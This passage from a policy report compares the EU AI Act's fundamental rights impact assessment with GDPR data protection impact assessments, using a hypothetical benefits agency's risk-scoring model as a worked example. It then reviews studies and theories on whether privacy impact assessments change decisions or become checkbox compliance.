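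For the benefits agency, two of the relevant rights are non-discrimination and social assistance. EU law does not list irregular earnings as a ground of discrimination, so the agency has to find out who the seasonal workers are. Suppose most of those in its area are migrants of one ethnic origin. Selecting them more often may then be indirect discrimination, which means that a rule neutral on its face puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The agency might arrive at these ratings, first for the original design and then with provisional payment during a review:

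| Rating | Non-discrimination, either design | Social assistance, payment withheld | Social assistance, provisional payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | High: past checks raise this group's scores | High: many applicants have no savings | Medium: some will have to repay money |
| Exposure | High: thousands of applicants a year | High: all entitled applicants under review | Medium: only those who lose part of the benefit |
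| Gravity | High: the same people come under suspicion each year | High: missed rent, possible eviction | Medium: a debt they can repay in instalments |
| Effort to reverse | High: the company must retrain the model | High: a lost home is hard to replace | Medium: the agency can reduce or cancel the debt |
| **Overall** | **High** | **High** | **Medium** |

Provisional payment reduces the risk to the right to social assistance but does not change whom the model selects. In the DPIA, the same safeguard brought a single score below the agency's threshold for high risk, and the agency could have stopped there. When each right is rated separately, the risk to non-discrimination stays high until someone changes the model or how the agency uses it. An average across rights would also have hidden this risk, especially if the agency had added ten other rights that the model hardly affects.

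An agency using the method can still be lenient with itself. It could call the unequal checks "medium" as easily as it could choose a two instead of a three. Article 27 also does not attach any consequence to a high rating, such as the GDPR's duty to consult the regulator.

### One template for two assessments

The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, has put the method into practice. Mantelero led the working group behind its FRIA model, which the authority presented in January 2025 after assessing four real cases. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports that Croatia, Brazil and the Basque Country were using the model as a reference later that year. In October 2026 the authority published free software that guides an organisation through describing its system, completing the four ratings for each right, identifying safeguards and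 determining the residual risk.

The authority has also worked on combining the FRIA with the DPIA. The 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* begins with a shared description of the project, its data, the AI system and the organisations involved. One early question is whether less intrusive methods could achieve the same results. The organisation then checks separately whether it needs each assessment, and completes the parts that apply. The benefits agency would describe its model once and use that description in both assessments.

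The DPIA part runs to about 40 pages, 18 of them on data security, while the FRIA part runs to five. The FRIA part is shorter partly because the organisation reuses the same short set of tables for each right. The heading for data subjects' views is in the DPIA part.

### Does the FRIA duplicate the DPIA?

Article 27(4) originally provided that where a DPIA already met one of the FRIA's obligations, the FRIA "shall complement" that DPIA. The July 2026 regulation replaced this wording. A deployer must still carry out the FRIA, but may now refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or copy parts of it into the FRIA.

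There is a good argument that the second assessment adds little. Article 35 of the GDPR covers risks to people's "rights and freedoms", not only to their privacy, and the regulators' 2017 guidelines include non-discrimination and freedom of speech among them. In its DPIA, the benefits agency identified the delay to seasonal workers, and it could also have found the possible ethnic discrimination there by asking who those workers were. An agency that has done its DPIA properly may reasonably prefer to spend its time testing the model instead of describing it again.

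EDRi accepts that a good DPIA should cover all fundamental rights but argues, without giving figures, that most controllers concentrate on data security. Mantelero's 2026 note, quoted by Rijo, draws on an analysis of DPIA practice and finds that "attention paid to fundamental rights other than data protection is limited". It adds that assessors tend to justify their decisions in data protection terms, which obscures their reasoning about other rights.

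Some harms also have little to do with personal data. Suppose the agency expects the model to save work and cuts its caseworkers, so that a review takes ten weeks instead of six. The agency still collects the same data and uses the same model, so it may see no reason to revise its DPIA. The staffing cut is more likely to come up in the FRIA, which covers the process around the model, including who reviews applications and how people complain. A similar problem arises if caseworkers assume that a high score means an error. A thorough DPIA could cover both problems, but the AI Act requires the FRIA to cover human oversight and complaints.

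The overlap is therefore large for an agency that did its DPIA well and small for one that wrote mostly about data security. The new rule on cross-references could let the second agency avoid the work its DPIA left out. EDRi fears that deployers will claim their DPIA covers everything and skip some or all of the FRIA. Article 27(4) allows a reference only where the DPIA already meets the obligation, but someone has to check that it does. The final template could make checking easier by requiring deployers to cite the exact DPIA section for each group and risk. If it accepts a reference to the whole DPIA, the authority would have to read the document to find what is missing.

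## Do the assessments change decisions? The charge of checkbox compliance

Critics charge that impact assessments lead to checkbox compliance, or completing the required document without letting it affect the decision or the design. This is hard to test, because an assessment rarely shows what an agency would have done without it. But in the early 2000s, two US departments planned to put similar radio chips in travel documents, and *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares their PIAs.

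### Two departments and one technology

The State Department wanted US passports to carry a chip holding the printed details and a photograph. Border officers could read the chip by radio, but a stranger with the right equipment might also be able to read it. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted chips in the arrival and departure forms of foreign visitors at land borders, as part of the US-VISIT programme.

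The State Department's PIA had seven paragraphs on less than two pages. It did not mention the radio technology, any privacy risk or any alternative, although official guidance required PIAs to discuss risks and alternatives. Staff had discussed the danger that the chip could be read secretly since January 2003, but the department ordered tests only in February 2005, several months after completing the PIA. That same month it proposed a passport rule without encryption, arguing that the chip held only what anyone could read on the page. After public criticism it added a cover that blocks radio signals, a locking code and encryption, and the launch was delayed by a year. The department never addressed whether a radio chip was the right technology.

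DHS wrote two PIAs for US-VISIT, of eight and 33 pages, although the guidance did not require one for data about foreigners. They described how data would move through the system and who would have access, and listed the threats and planned responses in charts. The system's chip would hold only a number that pointed to a database record. The department's privacy officer met with privacy and immigration groups, and their concerns influenced the design and later PIAs.

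Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference mainly to the privacy officer's independence, the staff's expertise and outside pressure. Nuala O'Connor Kelly, the DHS privacy officer, reported directly to the head of the department and kept others from editing her office's PIAs. At the State Department, an assistant secretary with many other duties was responsible for privacy. Kelly hired lawyers and technologists and placed privacy staff inside the operating units, including US-VISIT itself. She also won support for an advisory committee of outside experts, to whom officials had to explain their projects. DHS named the committee's first members only in February 2005, after both PIAs had appeared, so it could have affected only the later stages.

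The contrast is less clear than the page counts suggest. The passport also changed, but because of public criticism, not its PIA. DHS first published the US-VISIT assessment in January 2004, when it began deploying the system, too late to affect the decision to build it. DHS dropped the chips in 2007 because they could not show that the person leaving was the person who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the PIA process greatly helped reveal this problem, but ordinary testing might have revealed it too.

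In the government's 2006 figures, DHS as a whole lacked a compliant PIA for 76% of the systems that needed one. The State Department reported PIAs for 151% of its systems, apparently because it counted them differently. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, reported in Senate testimony that most State Department PIAs were one or two pages long (CDT 2008). In March 2008, contractors' employees had opened the passport files of three presidential candidates, and Nextgov's *No Hearings on Privacy Assessments?* (2008) linked the incident to agencies' lax attitude to PIAs. A careful PIA might have led to tighter access rules, but the incident does not prove that it would have.

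The success at DHS also depended on a few people. After Kelly resigned, her post was vacant for ten months. Her successor had less experience in privacy policy and used the office's powers less, although the statute had not changed.

### What later studies found

Clarke (2015) examined a larger sample in *Privacy Impact Assessments as a Control Mechanism for Australian National Security Initiatives*. He listed 72 counter-terrorism and related measures since 2001 that he thought clearly needed a PIA, and put each to five tests. According to Salinger Privacy's *How to bake a PIA* (2015), one test was whether there was any evidence of a PIA. He also checked whether advocacy groups took part and whether the agency published the report. Fifty-seven measures failed every test, and at most three passed all five.

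The Attorney-General's Department was responsible for 36 of the measures and involved advocacy groups in three of them. It carried out at least ten PIAs in secret. One of its PIAs covered a system for checking identity documents against government records. In January 2014 a consultancy asked the Australian Privacy Foundation, an advocacy group, for comments. The department signed the construction contract in mid-February, but the consultancy appears not to have delivered its PIA until May. A further report in 2015 said that advocacy groups "were consulted", which Clarke says is false.

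Clarke relied heavily on his own archives and the foundation's, and he writes as an opponent of the measures. He would also have missed any PIA that stayed secret, though neither a secret PIA nor a missing one could inform public debate. His figures are strong evidence about national security, where secrecy and political pressure are greatest, and weaker evidence about a benefits office.

*Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) reviews 45 studies of PIAs in practice, found by searching four databases. Many of the studies reported that PIAs helped organisations comply with the law, find risks early and explain privacy to developers. Many also described organisations starting PIAs after the design was fixed, or completing PIAs that were then "put on a shelf". Some assessors depended for their income on the organisation they were assessing, and some organisations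 never carried out the recommended safeguards.

The review does not show how common each outcome is. Only four of the studies used surveys, and most of the qualitative studies described their data collection and analysis poorly. In some of the favourable accounts, companies such as Nokia and Vodafone were describing their own PIAs. The review also includes Clarke's study and later work by Bamberger and Mulligan, so it does not independently confirm either.

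Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026), in *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries in early 2025, nearly seven years after the GDPR made DPIAs compulsory. Their answers suggest that the duty produced more assessments without a common practice:

- **Methods.** Fourteen used methods developed in-house or for clients. Twelve had no explicit criteria for deciding whether an assessment was good enough.
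- **Data subjects.** Twenty-one discussed involving the people affected. Eleven of them said this happened rarely or never, and five said they did it. Reasons for leaving people out included cost and confidentiality.
- **Publication.** Of the 21 who discussed publication, ten said that organisations do not publish the assessments, and five said that theirs do.
- **Benefits.** Most described benefits to the organisation, above all compliance and a better view of what it does with data. Fifteen also named benefits to data subjects, such as finding and reducing risks.
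- **Assessment fatigue.** Six worried about the extra work that AI laws would bring, and one of them used this phrase. Five had already carried out a FRIA. Several wanted to build the FRIA on the DPIA to save time.

Several interviewees said organisations often treat the assessment as an afterthought, and one said the finished document is set aside and forgotten. But another said they would stop a project if the whole of it was high-risk, and another said they block an activity when its risks are too high. Wairimu and colleagues included a question in their interview guide about whether PIAs had led to changes in systems, but they do not report how many interviewees said yes. They found their interviewees through professional contacts and do not claim the sample is representative.

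None of this research shows whether people suffered less harm. Interviews record what professionals remember and choose to tell, and counts of documents measure procedure. To measure harm, researchers would have to follow similar systems with good, poor and no assessments, and record outcomes such as wrongly delayed payments. Fair comparisons are difficult because organisations tend to assess their riskiest systems, which may cause more harm even after a good assessment. The benefits agency could at least count how many entitled seasonal workers fell behind with their rent before and after it introduced provisional payments, although a fall would not show that the DPIA helped, because the agency might have introduced the payments without one.

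### Why assessments become paperwork

Ari Waldman, a law professor, offers one explanation in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Companies respond to vague privacy laws with symbols of compliance, such as policies, training and impact assessments. Regulators and judges may then accept these symbols as proof that a company obeys the law, so the company has little reason to change its products. The State Department's 151% figure and the answers of interviewees who named compliance as the main benefit both fit this account well.

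The Australian measures fit Waldman's theory of symbolic compliance less well. Many agencies there did not produce even a symbolic PIA, probably because nobody with power over them asked for one. The theory also cannot explain why DHS did so much more than the State Department, and more than the guidance required. It describes organisations that have to satisfy someone who looks only at the paperwork, and applies less well to those that nobody checks or where a privacy officer has real authority.

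In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), law professor Andrew Selbst separates two aims of assessment: to make developers consider harm early enough to prevent it, and to create records from which the public and lawmakers can learn. Regulators depend on firms for both, because firms know most about their own systems. But firms want to make money and avoid liability, and an engineer who writes down a serious risk may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. Selbst therefore expects prevention to be difficult in the short term, but records can be useful even if firms comply imperfectly.

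Public agencies have similar incentives. Bamberger and Mulligan point out that privacy is a secondary duty for agencies and often conflicts with their main task. An agency that pays benefits, for example, wants to find errors quickly, and a DPIA may slow it down. The evidence supports Selbst's doubts about prevention, but it also weakens the hope that lawmakers can learn from the records, because organisations keep most DPIAs to themselves, as the interviews suggest. Publication might help, although some organisations in the 2024 review said staff would criticise a project less openly if the public could read their comments.

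Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, question what the assessments measure. An "impact" is what assessors choose to define and record, while a harm is what happens to a person, and the two can differ. For the benefits agency, the impact might be the average length of a review, which would not reveal a harm such as an eviction. The Canadian visa study found a similar gap between the official ratings and applicants' accounts of waiting.

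Metcalf and colleagues also argue that an assessment creates accountability only if the organisation has to answer to a body that can judge its work and demand changes. The history of environmental impact statements supports this argument. Many US agencies resisted the statements at first. The White House's environmental council then issued increasingly detailed guidelines, and courts stopped projects whose statements fell short. Agencies hired specialists and changed how they worked. PIAs had no comparable enforcement, and by early 2008 nobody had challenged one in court.

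However, giving regulators enforcement powers is not enough if they don't use them. Australia's privacy commissioner gained the power to order agencies to carry out PIAs in March 2014, but more than a year later Clarke found no sign that the commissioner had used it. Seven of the 26 professionals in the 2026 study complained of weak enforcement by data protection authorities, and some said that authorities did not follow up on DPIAs.

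Numerical scores also depend on choices the organisation makes for itself. *Technocracy, pseudoscience & performative compliance* (Balsa, 2023) examines a method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that, like many DPIAs, multiplies likelihood by impact. The organisation first states its own privacy goals and how much risk it will tolerate. It then draws a diagram of the system, and so decides what counts as part of it. The benefits agency could leave out the tax authority that supplies its income data, and the assessment would then miss any errors in that data. Each choice may be reasonable, but together they let a determined organisation reach the result it wants, as a team whose score is near a threshold in Canada's questionnaire could.

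An auditor would struggle to prove the result wrong. Toxicologists can estimate the harm from a dose of a chemical because they have data and tested models, but Balsa finds nothing similar for most privacy harms, such as loss of trust or autonomy. Some interviewees in the 2026 study also doubted the scores, one because the harms and benefits fall on different people. Balsa's analysis shows where an organisation could manipulate a score, but not how often organisations do so. Balsa does not propose giving up risk assessments altogether.

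### The case for imperfect assessments

Supporters reply that an organisation can learn from even a weak assessment, because someone has to find out what data a system uses, who receives them and who is responsible for the risks. Eight of the professionals valued this overview, and six said that DPIAs made colleagues more aware of data protection. Selbst expects such experience to accumulate and make firms more willing to cooperate. The DHS case supports this only in part, since Kelly hired people who already had the expertise, and the office lost much of its influence when she left.

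A stronger argument for PIAs is that they leave a record. A poor PIA shows outsiders what an agency failed to consider, and they can use that against it. CDT wrote to the Secretary of State in 2007 about the thin passport assessment but never received a reply. In Australia, a journalist used a freedom of information request to obtain a 2008 PIA of a plan to track vehicles by their number plates. The published assessment of Canada's youth work permit tool was also useful to immigration lawyers. A regulator or court can use a PIA to compare what an organisation promised with what it later did. These uses require someone to obtain the document, which took about three years in the number plate case.

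Standard forms could make good assessments easier to produce. Two of the professionals called for a common method or template, and the EDPB's 2026 template and the Commission's draft FRIA template respond to such demand. Smaller organisations would no longer have to design their own procedure, and regulators could compare answers more easily. But one interviewee observed that a template can ensure that people fill in every field, but not that their answers are correct. Standard forms also make empty assessments easier to produce, so they help most if organisations spend the time they save on testing and consultation, and if someone checks the answers.

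### Signs that an assessment affected the decision

A reader with an assessment, and perhaps the contract and some meeting records, can look for several signs of whether the assessment changed any decisions. The table applies them to the benefits agency.

| What to check | Sign of influence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The agency finished a first version before it signed the contract for the model | The assessment is dated after the contract or just before launch |
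| Options rejected | The agency compared the model with a random sample and fixed rules, and gives the results | The document describes only the model the agency bought |
| Objections | The agency reports what a claimants' group said about seasonal workers and how it responded | The document says only that the agency consulted "stakeholders" |
| Design changes | The risk of missed rent leads to provisional payment, which then appears in the payment software's specification | The safeguards are general promises with no deadline or person responsible |
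| Authority | Someone outside the project team could delay or stop the launch | The team that wants the model approves its own assessment |
| Follow-up | The agency publishes how long reviews take for people with irregular earnings, and revises the assessment | Nobody has opened the document since launch |

The link between a finding and a change is the most informative of these signs, because dates and signatures are easier to arrange, but it can still mislead. The Australian number plate plan stalled after its PIA, but only because the government did not fund it. A reader who knew only the order of events might have credited the PIA. Readers can also overlook a PIA's influence. If privacy staff worked with the designers from the start, the final document may list few changes because the team had already made them.

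Earlier drafts of an assessment would often show whether it changed the agency's plans, since they would describe those plans before anyone objected, but drafts are hard to get. In 2006 a US federal court let the Transportation Security Administration withhold draft PIAs for an airline passenger screening system because they came before the agency's final decision.
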